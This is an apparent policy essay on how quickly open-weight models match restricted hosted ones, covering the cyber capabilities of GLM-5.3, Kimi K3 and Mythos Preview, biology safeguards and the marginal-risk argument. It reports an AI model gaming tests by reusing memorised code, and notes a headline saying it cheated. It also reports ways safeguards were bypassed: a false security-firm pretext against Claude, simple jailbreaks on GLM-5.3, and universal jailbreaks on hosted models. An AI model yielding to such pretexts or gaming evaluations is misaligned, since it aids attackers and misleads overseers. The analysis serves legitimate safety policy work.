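The operators of nudify services needed an open-weight image model to run on their servers, and they got one when Stable Diffusion was released, about four months after DALL-E 2. For the language models now subject to hacking and biology restrictions, recent estimates of the lag range from about two to eight months, in large part because researchers measure it differently.

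### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any piece of text in a plausible style. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion. It then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million on 20 August. OpenAI said in August that nobody had yet released a model as large as the full GPT-2.

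On 22 August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released an open equivalent of GPT-2, 189 days after OpenAI announced the original. They adapted public code, rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and used cloud computing worth about $50,000. Their model did about as well as GPT-2 on standard language tests. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

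That leaves open whether the staged release prevented any misuse or whether GPT-2 was not very useful to propagandists. The case also fits the definition of lag only loosely, because OpenAI never sold access to the full model. It does show how little a copy once cost. Two people with $50,000 could not reproduce a leading model in 2026, so an open equivalent now depends on a company that can afford to train one and is willing to release its weights.

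### Counting back from an open model

Developers of open models now rarely try to copy a particular hosted model, so researchers compare test scores. They take an open model's score and look for the first hosted model that reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first publicly available hosted model to score that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, so the open model's lag at release was 64 days.

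By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model, then drops. So averaging the lag over every day gives a higher figure than averaging only the lags at release. For Kimi's first month, the daily average was about 78 days.

For a safeguard, the relevant open model is the first one that can do the blocked task, whoever publishes it. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December with a score of 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed 323 four weeks before Ergo, so the wait for an open model at that level was at most 148 days.

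None of these numbers measures how far open models trail today's frontier. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with 368, 31 points above Kimi. No open model has reached 368, so nobody knows the lag for that level yet. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) drew the same distinction for Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2, which matched a hosted model that was 3.4 months old but scored 51 on a related index when the best hosted model scored 60. A lab about to restrict a new model can only guess how long the new capabilities will stay exclusive, based on how long older ones did.

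### The published estimates

| Published | Measured by | Subject | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, two open models of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
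| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. For its 2025 estimate, it plotted the best hosted and best open scores over time, then averaged how much later the open line reached each level that both had reached. The lag averaged 3.5 months, though the uncertainty was wide: the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3.

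The cases behind that average vary widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta published in July 2024, was level with the best hosted model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when the difference in scores is not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2 qualified with a score of 125 against GPT-4's 126.

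Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best hosted models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best hosted model was not significantly better. It re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the runs.

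If Epoch AI had required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average would have been six months. The choice of rule matters for models such as Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. Kimi K2.6 had not caught up under the strict rule, but it may well have under the lenient one, because the uncertainty range for its score ran from 148.4 to 159.3.

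The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew. The first figure is an average over capability levels across almost three years, while the second is an average over days in a five-month period. Four months is also well inside the first estimate's confidence interval.

### Is the cyber lag growing or shrinking?

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability directly. Researchers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. They also had models attack simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete those steps.

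GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best hosted models from four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model can stall on one by lacking a hacking skill or by losing track of a long plan. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking.

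In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), which looks like a reversal. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3, the leading open model by then, scored 160 on a cyber version of the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and both GPT-5.5 (162) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (165) had passed 160 in April.

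The six to seven months are counted from those releases to October. But Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) note in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that Z.AI had already released GLM-5.3 in August. AISI counts to the open model's release, which makes the lag behind the April models only about four months. The two organisations therefore probably don't disagree much, and the later figure isn't a sign that open models are falling further behind. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

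No comparable cyber estimate exists yet for the open models of November and December. Raschka's figures are the newest, but they cover general ability.

Predictions that the lag will soon disappear have been inaccurate. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take this projection very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open model was 93 days behind on Raschka's index.

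Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different method and finds a similar lag, with open models about 4.4 months behind hosted ones. It draws on data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Hosted models double their task length roughly every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the best hosted model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven hours, which would be enough for a great deal of misuse.

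### One model, five answers

The choice of test matters about as much as the method of counting. Three groups estimated how far GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was behind hosted models. One was the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | Hosted model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
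| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All benchmarks (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags vary even more. yaroslavvb puts it 2.2 months behind, AISI about five months behind on short cyber tasks, and CAISI about eight months behind overall. On AISI's simulated network, it did worse than a hosted model released seven months earlier, which was not the best at hacking even in its own time.

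One reason is that developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and never published. On a public coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 solved 75% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On the unpublished test, the scores were 42% and 78%. Tuning can't explain the whole difference, because the tests cover different skills and the public one leaves strong models little room to improve. Still, the difference suggests that lags estimated from public benchmarks are too short, and Epoch AI makes the same point about its own estimate.

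In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that a single fixed set of benchmarks is a poor way to compare old and new models, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. A test that was hard in 2023 cannot distinguish between the best models of 2026, and a test from 2026 gives mostly noise for models from 2023.

### What the estimates leave out

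Weak *elicitation* lowers a model's score, which is the opposite effect of benchmark tuning. Eliciting a capability means getting the best performance out of a model through good instructions, suitable software and enough attempts. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.AI supplied. People who download a model can spend months on such improvements and can train it further for one task. The open model's score on release day is therefore a minimum, at least for skilled users.

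Anyone who can send a hosted model enough questions can train another model on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Releasing a hosted model therefore also gives competitors material to copy it. None of the lag estimates separates distillation from the open developers' own work. Followers seem to need fewer resources. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-5, and it came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. The computing figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and better training methods could account for much of the saving.

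If distillation matters a lot, restricting access to a model should lengthen the lag, because fewer outsiders can collect its answers. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, yet by August GLM-5.3 was within five points of it on Epoch AI's cyber index. Restricting one model evidently didn't lengthen the lag much, although OpenAI also released a similarly capable model in April.

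The estimates also measure from a hosted model's release. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lab can therefore begin to prepare before its competitors have anything to study, though outsiders still wait just as long between the hosted and open releases.

Every lag depends on a few companies continuing to publish weights, which may be the most important thing the estimates leave out. On 3 December the best American open model was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as the best Chinese one. If Chinese developers had not published their weights, the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

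Companies sometimes change their policies on releasing weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba released the weights of Wan and Qwen3-TTS but has kept some of its strongest language models available only as hosted services. Mozilla reports that a major US lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. Mozilla's ranking also includes a separate category for models whose developers had promised weights but not released them.

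Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the safety consultancy Concordia AI said this was the first time they knew of that a Chinese lab had publicly given that justification. If other developers do the same, open equivalents could take longer to appear for dangerous capabilities than for general ability. GLM-5.3 still came out in August, so the delay was short.

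### From matching scores to easy use

An open model with an equivalent score is of little use to someone who can't run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has about a trillion parameters, while a good gaming computer can handle perhaps 40 billion.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki says that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. That period starts when the hosted model comes out, so it includes the wait for the first open equivalent. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that the real lag could be somewhat longer. The estimate is more than a year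 old, so the gap may have changed.

Simple interfaces come next. Stable Diffusion got them within months, and a ready-made notebook for VibeVoice appeared three days after its release. For hacking, the equivalent is software that lets a model run commands and keep working through a long attack. Professional testers already have such software, but a beginner has to find it and get it working.

Specialised variants can also arrive quickly. For example, Flux add-ons for depicting real people appeared within four months. A variant can make a mediocre open model good enough for one task, so an open equivalent for that task may exist before open models match closed ones on general benchmarks.

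Finally, other companies run the model for their customers. In image generation this step took the longest, at least to reach a large scale. Graphika counted 34 such services 13 months after Stable Diffusion's release, though many had surely started earlier.

Large language models often reach this step first. Specialist hosts such as Fireworks and Together offer open models through their own APIs, so customers don't need a data centre or a gaming computer. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks alone handles over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. These hosts could add their own safeguards, as could the operators of Hugging Face's Spaces.

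Hosted open models can also be cheap. AISI calculated that, at the developers' own prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was the weakest of these, but about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Claude.

The time from parity to easy use therefore varies widely. It was many months for nudify services, which needed someone to build a business around the model. It can be days for a general-purpose language model, although the user still has to know what to ask for.

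### Five technologies compared

| Capability | Restricted or hosted model | Open equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-2, February 2019 | Brown University copy, August 2019 | 189 days |
| Images | DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 138 days from the announcement, 131 from the paper |
| Voice, basic cloning | Voice Engine preview, March 2024 | Open tools already existed | None |
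| Voice, commercial quality | Voice Engine preview, March 2024 | Qwen3-TTS, January 2026 | Up to 22 months |
| Face swapping | No hosted model came first | Reddit program, late 2017 | No lag |
| Cyber | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | About 4 months |

The table has two rows for voice because the wait depends on the purpose. A phone fraudster didn't have to wait. An audiobook publisher may have waited almost two years. That estimate is uncertain because Alibaba compared Qwen3-TTS with other commercial systems, not with Voice Engine, and because an earlier open model might have been good enough.

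The cyber row is also approximate. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see a free competitor. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scores slightly below Mythos Preview, so a strict test of parity would give a longer lag.

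Open equivalents for text, images and cyber each took four to six months to appear, a surprisingly narrow range for technologies seven years apart. Three cases are too few to treat this lag as a constant, and the table probably makes the typical lag look too short. It leaves out capabilities that open developers have not yet matched, including everything that Claude Fable 5.2 can do and Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot, because their lag can't be measured yet.

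## How long do safeguards on cyber and biology capabilities hold?

In April 2026 Anthropic refused to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. 143 days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can do much of the same work. During that period, open models matched some of the restricted skills well before others. Biology has no comparable public record, and the argument for safeguards there depends more on how much harm a single misuse could do than on how long open models take to catch up.

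### April: Mythos Preview

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it only for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it gave trusted defenders a head start.

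*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a baseline for judging the open models that followed. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises, and no model had solved any of these before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

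The simulated network has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected companies once someone had given it access to their networks. The model got stuck on a second simulation, which included industrial equipment.

### June and July: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. It was about as good at hacking as the best hosted models of February, but well behind Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, it solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while Mythos Preview solved 66%. The gap was larger on ExploitBench, which scores how powerful an attack a model can build from a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

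Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. The British and American institutes tested it together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the top two |
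| ExploitBench tasks that ended with the attacker able to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

The institutes tested the US models with their outer filters switched off, so the table compares what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3 ran with its own safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts matters because Mythos Preview had become the first model of any kind to finish that network only about three months earlier. Mythos Preview finished it in three of its ten attempts, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The exploit result is much stronger evidence of a gap, because Kimi K3 failed 41 times out of 41, and a model anywhere near as good as the leaders would not.

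### August: a two-week delay

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. The company said the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. This 14-day delay accounts for about a tenth of the 143 days.

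Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training stays in a downloaded copy. The licence adds little protection. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), it requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service.

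Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of a competitor, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios and met no refusals. The two weeks gave Z.ai's security partners an early look at the model but don't seem to have made the published version much harder to misuse.

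Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and just below the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The true gap is probably a little larger, because CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 three points lower than Z.ai did. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploit code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

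Long attacks were still difficult for GLM-5.3, which completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Some tests of finding flaws may be unreliable, because GLM-5.3 used code it had memorized in training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined.

| Date in 2026 | What open models could do | What still had no open equivalent |
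|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Easier hacking tasks | Mythos Preview's network attacks and exploits |
| 16 June (GLM-5.2) | Short tasks at the level of February's hosted models | The same |
| Late July (Kimi K3) | The whole simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts | Exploits that give the attacker full control; reliable network attacks |
| 28 August (GLM-5.3) | Working exploits from start to finish | The reliability of the newest hosted models |
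| Early December (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo) | Not yet clear, because comparable cyber tests are missing | Not yet clear |

### Why partial parity ends some safeguards and not others

The same restriction on a model can be nearly useless for one task and fully effective for another, depending on what open models can do. In late July, GLM-5.2 could already help with short, routine hacking tasks, so a hosted model's refusal only added inconvenience. At the time, though, no open model could produce a browser exploit that gave an attacker full control.

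The network attack was somewhere in between. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. That is good enough for a criminal who attacks many small companies with weak security, but much less useful against a bank, where the first failed attempt may alert the security team. For someone attacking a bank, a hosted model that succeeds six or seven times in ten was still much more useful than Kimi K3, so a safeguard that blocked their access to the hosted model was still very useful.

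Partial parity also affects refusals and vetting differently. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. Professional testers build exploits too, so the request often doesn't reveal whether the user is a criminal. Vetting avoids some of this problem by checking who the user is. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An attacker can now use GLM-5.3 instead, but still can't use the hosted models that have since surpassed it.

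### What defenders did with the time

The lag matters to AISI partly because it gives defenders time to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner made a similar argument in 2025 and called this period an "adaptation buffer". She argued that trying to stop a capability from spreading is mostly futile because it keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, and that governments and companies should use the time before it spreads to strengthen their defences.

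For exploit-building, the gap between Mythos Preview and a comparable open-weight model was a little under five months. In July, AISI had warned that the lag it measured for GLM-5.2 could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 largely repeated that jump in August.

Defenders did use the window. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone then has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix, release it in an update and get people to install it. Confirmation alone can take a lot of work. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites an earlier project in which AI-generated tests crashed programs 759 times, and people who reviewed the crashes by hand confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. The number of vulnerabilities Glasswing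 found is therefore a poor guide to how much safer users became.

The repairs can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before shipping them to users and describes them as ordinary improvements. Ament and colleagues call the interval between publication and delivery the "patch gap", and they tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit it. They gave the model a version of Firefox, simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out. The model had to work out which changes were security fixes and which flaws they revealed.

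GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions tested, for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a web page for the attacker to read a file on the victim's computer. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that these were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October, and that Firefox 159 fixes the vulnerability. GLM-5.3 could not have memorised these fixes, because Mozilla published them after Z.ai had released the model. Irregular's doubts about remembered code therefore apply much less here.

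A flaw that defenders fixed in May and users patched by August was no longer useful to an attacker with GLM-5.3. A flaw whose fix was public but not yet installed may have become more dangerous, since attackers could now use an open model to turn the fix into an attack cheaply. Time spent speeding up updates was probably worth at least as much as time spent finding more flaws. Companies that were slow to install updates got little from the preparation window, regardless of which flaws Glasswing found.

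Restricted access also leaves most defenders out. Z.ai argued that advanced security tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to users chosen by a few companies. This argument has some support, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI thinks this defensive benefit is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Both can be right, since an open model helps a company with engineers like Hugging Face's but does very little for a hospital that can't keep its software up to date.

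### Which models do attackers use?

The best-documented attackers used hosted models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November it reported that spies had used the same tool against about thirty targets and broken into a few of them. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The spies got around Claude's refusals by telling the model it worked for a security firm and was running defensive tests. Anthropic detected both operations and banned the accounts.

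Open models were available at the time, so these attackers either preferred the better model or didn't want the trouble of running their own. Either way, the provider's monitoring could detect them. Open models were further behind on hacking in 2025 than they are now, which gave attackers a good reason to accept the risk of detection.

This record is heavily skewed, though, because Anthropic can see what people do with Claude but not what they do with a model on their own machines. An attacker who uses a private copy of GLM-5.3 will probably never appear in a lab's threat report. Attacks with open models are mostly discovered when the attacker uses the model through somebody else's server. In November 2025, Google reported that malware from APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, had queried an open Qwen model for commands through Hugging Face's API. The company running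 the model could have blocked those requests, even though the model's developer could not.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects attackers to switch to open-weight models. He argues that no single task, such as writing exploits, holds back most of the criminal economy. A private assistant that can help with every stage of a break-in, while its owner supervises a team of such agents, would change it. On this view, GLM-5.2 mattered more than Mythos Preview, even though it was much worse at exploits, because criminals could run it without anyone watching.

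His argument is plausible, and it fits the behaviour of dark-web forums that avoid hosted image generators for fear of being traced. But a language model of this size is harder to run than an image generator. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen, far more than any gaming graphics card has. An organised gang can rent the hardware, but a lone beginner will more likely use a company that hosts the model. If attackers do move to open models, the least skilled will therefore probably still go through a company that could watch for abuse.

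### Biology: who refuses what?

According to The Next Web's account of SaferAI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. It refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both harmless and harmful applications. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI could not finish that part of the test.

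CAISI's results are less stark. It put a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, other Chinese open models, and hosted US models with their public safeguards on. GLM-5.2 answered fewer questions than the other Chinese models, so it does refuse some, but it answered many more than the US models, and in more detail. The two organisations' results probably differ because they asked different questions. GLM-5.2 also responded differently to hacking requests depending on how they were worded, rejecting openly malicious ones but building exploits when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose.

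CAISI also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. These often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so someone using them might get less help than someone who simply asked. CAISI did not test copies of the model with the refusals removed, so it calls its results a lower bound. It scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

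Safeguards on hosted models also vary in strength. Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A patient user could therefore find it easiest to get forbidden biology advice from a poorly protected hosted model. Unlike developers of open-weight models, however, xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses for every user.

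Filtering the training data still looks like the best safeguard for open models. Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, summarises an experiment called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers removed material related to biological risk from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did little better than guessing on tests of that knowledge. They still scored well below unfiltered models after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

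If large open models worked like this, hosted safeguards on biology could stay useful for much longer than the general lag suggests, because open models would keep improving at everything else without matching hosted models on biology. But this may not hold for larger models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, nearly fifty times as many as the models in the experiment, and a more capable model may be able to work out more of what it was never taught. Users can also supply the missing information, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences tested withstood that combined with further training.

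### Why one severe event changes the calculation

If 90% of the users blocked by an abusive-image filter go elsewhere, the filter provides a tenth of its original protection, and a provider may reasonably ask whether that justifies the burden on everyone else. A tenth of the protection against a biological attack may still be very valuable, because such an attack could kill a very large number of people at once.

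As a made-up example, suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points. It saves 1,000 lives a year on average. If an open-weight equivalent appears and the safeguard loses 90% of its effect, it still saves 100 a year. The weakness of this argument for keeping the safeguard is that nobody knows the real probabilities, and a big enough imagined disaster can justify almost any restriction on researchers who have done nothing wrong.

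The people biology safeguards are meant to stop also differ from most people who try to make fake nudes. Very few people want to cause an epidemic, and those who do are almost by definition determined, so displacement to open-weight models could be high. But a determined person who can't set up a very large model, or can't tell a good answer from a confident mistake, might still depend on a hosted service. Logging may matter more here than for images, because a pattern of suspicious questions could lead investigators to someone before an attack.

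### How much do models really help?

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Much of the disagreement about biology safeguards is about the size of this uplift. To misuse biology, a person needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and a model's score on written questions doesn't measure the first three.

Two trials from January 2024 found that language models gave little help. OpenAI gave 100 biologists and students research tasks related to biological threats. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. The GPT-4 group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had teams plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with a language model and plans made without one. Both trials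 tested planning on paper with models that are now about three years old, so they are weak evidence about GLM-5.3 or anything newer.

Companies have since acted without settling the question. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training, though it did not claim to have shown this. Sceptics can fairly call that a low bar, but the alternative is to wait for clear proof of uplift, which in the worst case would be an attack.

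Cyber uplift is easier to demonstrate because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3's exploits work. How much that adds to real crime is still disputed. Attackers already break into badly maintained systems without AI, and the simulated networks have no defenders to stop an intruder. If open models do make a difference, the first sign should be more attacks on flaws that already have a published fix, as Chmura predicted in April. Security teams could check their own records for this by comparing how quickly attacks followed each fix before and after 28 August.

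## Should a lab relax a safeguard because others offer the same capability without it?

Since August 2026, anyone with enough hardware has been able to build working exploits with GLM-5.3. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a lab whose hosted model still refuses such work may be turning away honest security testers without stopping attackers.

### The marginal-risk argument

The case for dropping the refusal rests on marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor and co-authors applied this concept to open-weight models in 2024, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls it central to many risk analyses. Applied to a hosted safeguard, the argument runs like this:

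1. Other tools already offer the capability without the safeguard.
2. The people whom the safeguard blocks would use one of those tools and get about the same result.
3. Removing the safeguard would therefore add little harm.
4. Keeping it has a cost, because it also blocks legitimate requests.
5. A lab should judge a safeguard by how much it changes the total amount of harm.
6. The lab should therefore remove it.

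A lab can test premise 1 directly, but premise 2 depends on displacement, which the lab cannot observe. No test can settle premise 5, because it is a moral claim. In 2022, Casper and co-authors also reasoned from the least protected access point, but concluded that the first developer shares the blame for the copies.

People who agree on every test result can still disagree about marginal risk if they use different baselines. A new model will show a large increase in risk compared with a search engine, but may show none compared with last month's best open model. Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on a baseline.

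Developers mostly apply the argument to open releases. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested its practical knowledge of risky biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading hosted models, and two open models that were already available, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. By that comparison the release added little, although OpenAI's researchers still concluded that it could add new biological capabilities. Tse and colleagues likewise weigh the benefits of openness against marginal risk at each stage of a release.

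### From publishing weights to removing a filter

Kapoor and his co-authors identified five distinctive properties of open-weight models. More people can get them, users can customise them more, and users can adapt and run them locally. The developer cannot withdraw access or monitor use. When a lab removes a filter from a hosted service, only the first property clearly applies. The lab can still log use, ban users and quickly restore the filter. Wrongly removing a filter is therefore much easier to correct than wrongly releasing a model's weights, which is a point in favour of relaxing the safeguard.

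Other differences between hosted and open models weaken the case for relaxing a hosted model's safeguard. Someone who can run one downloadable model can easily run another of similar size, but a hosted app takes far less effort to use than either. Premise 2, that blocked users would go elsewhere, is therefore less likely to hold for a hosted service than for an open release. The hosted model may also be better at the task, in which case the open model isn't a full replacement.

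Tse and colleagues write that hosted models can have higher risk thresholds than open ones because built-in safeguards and restricted access reduce some of the risk. Since the higher threshold depends partly on those safeguards, a lab cannot use it as a reason to remove them.

The answer also depends on which safeguard the lab removes. A lab that stops refusing exploit requests but keeps its identity checks and logs can still trace an attacker. If it drops the logs as well, its service is nearly as private as a downloaded model and much easier to use.

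### Small increases add up

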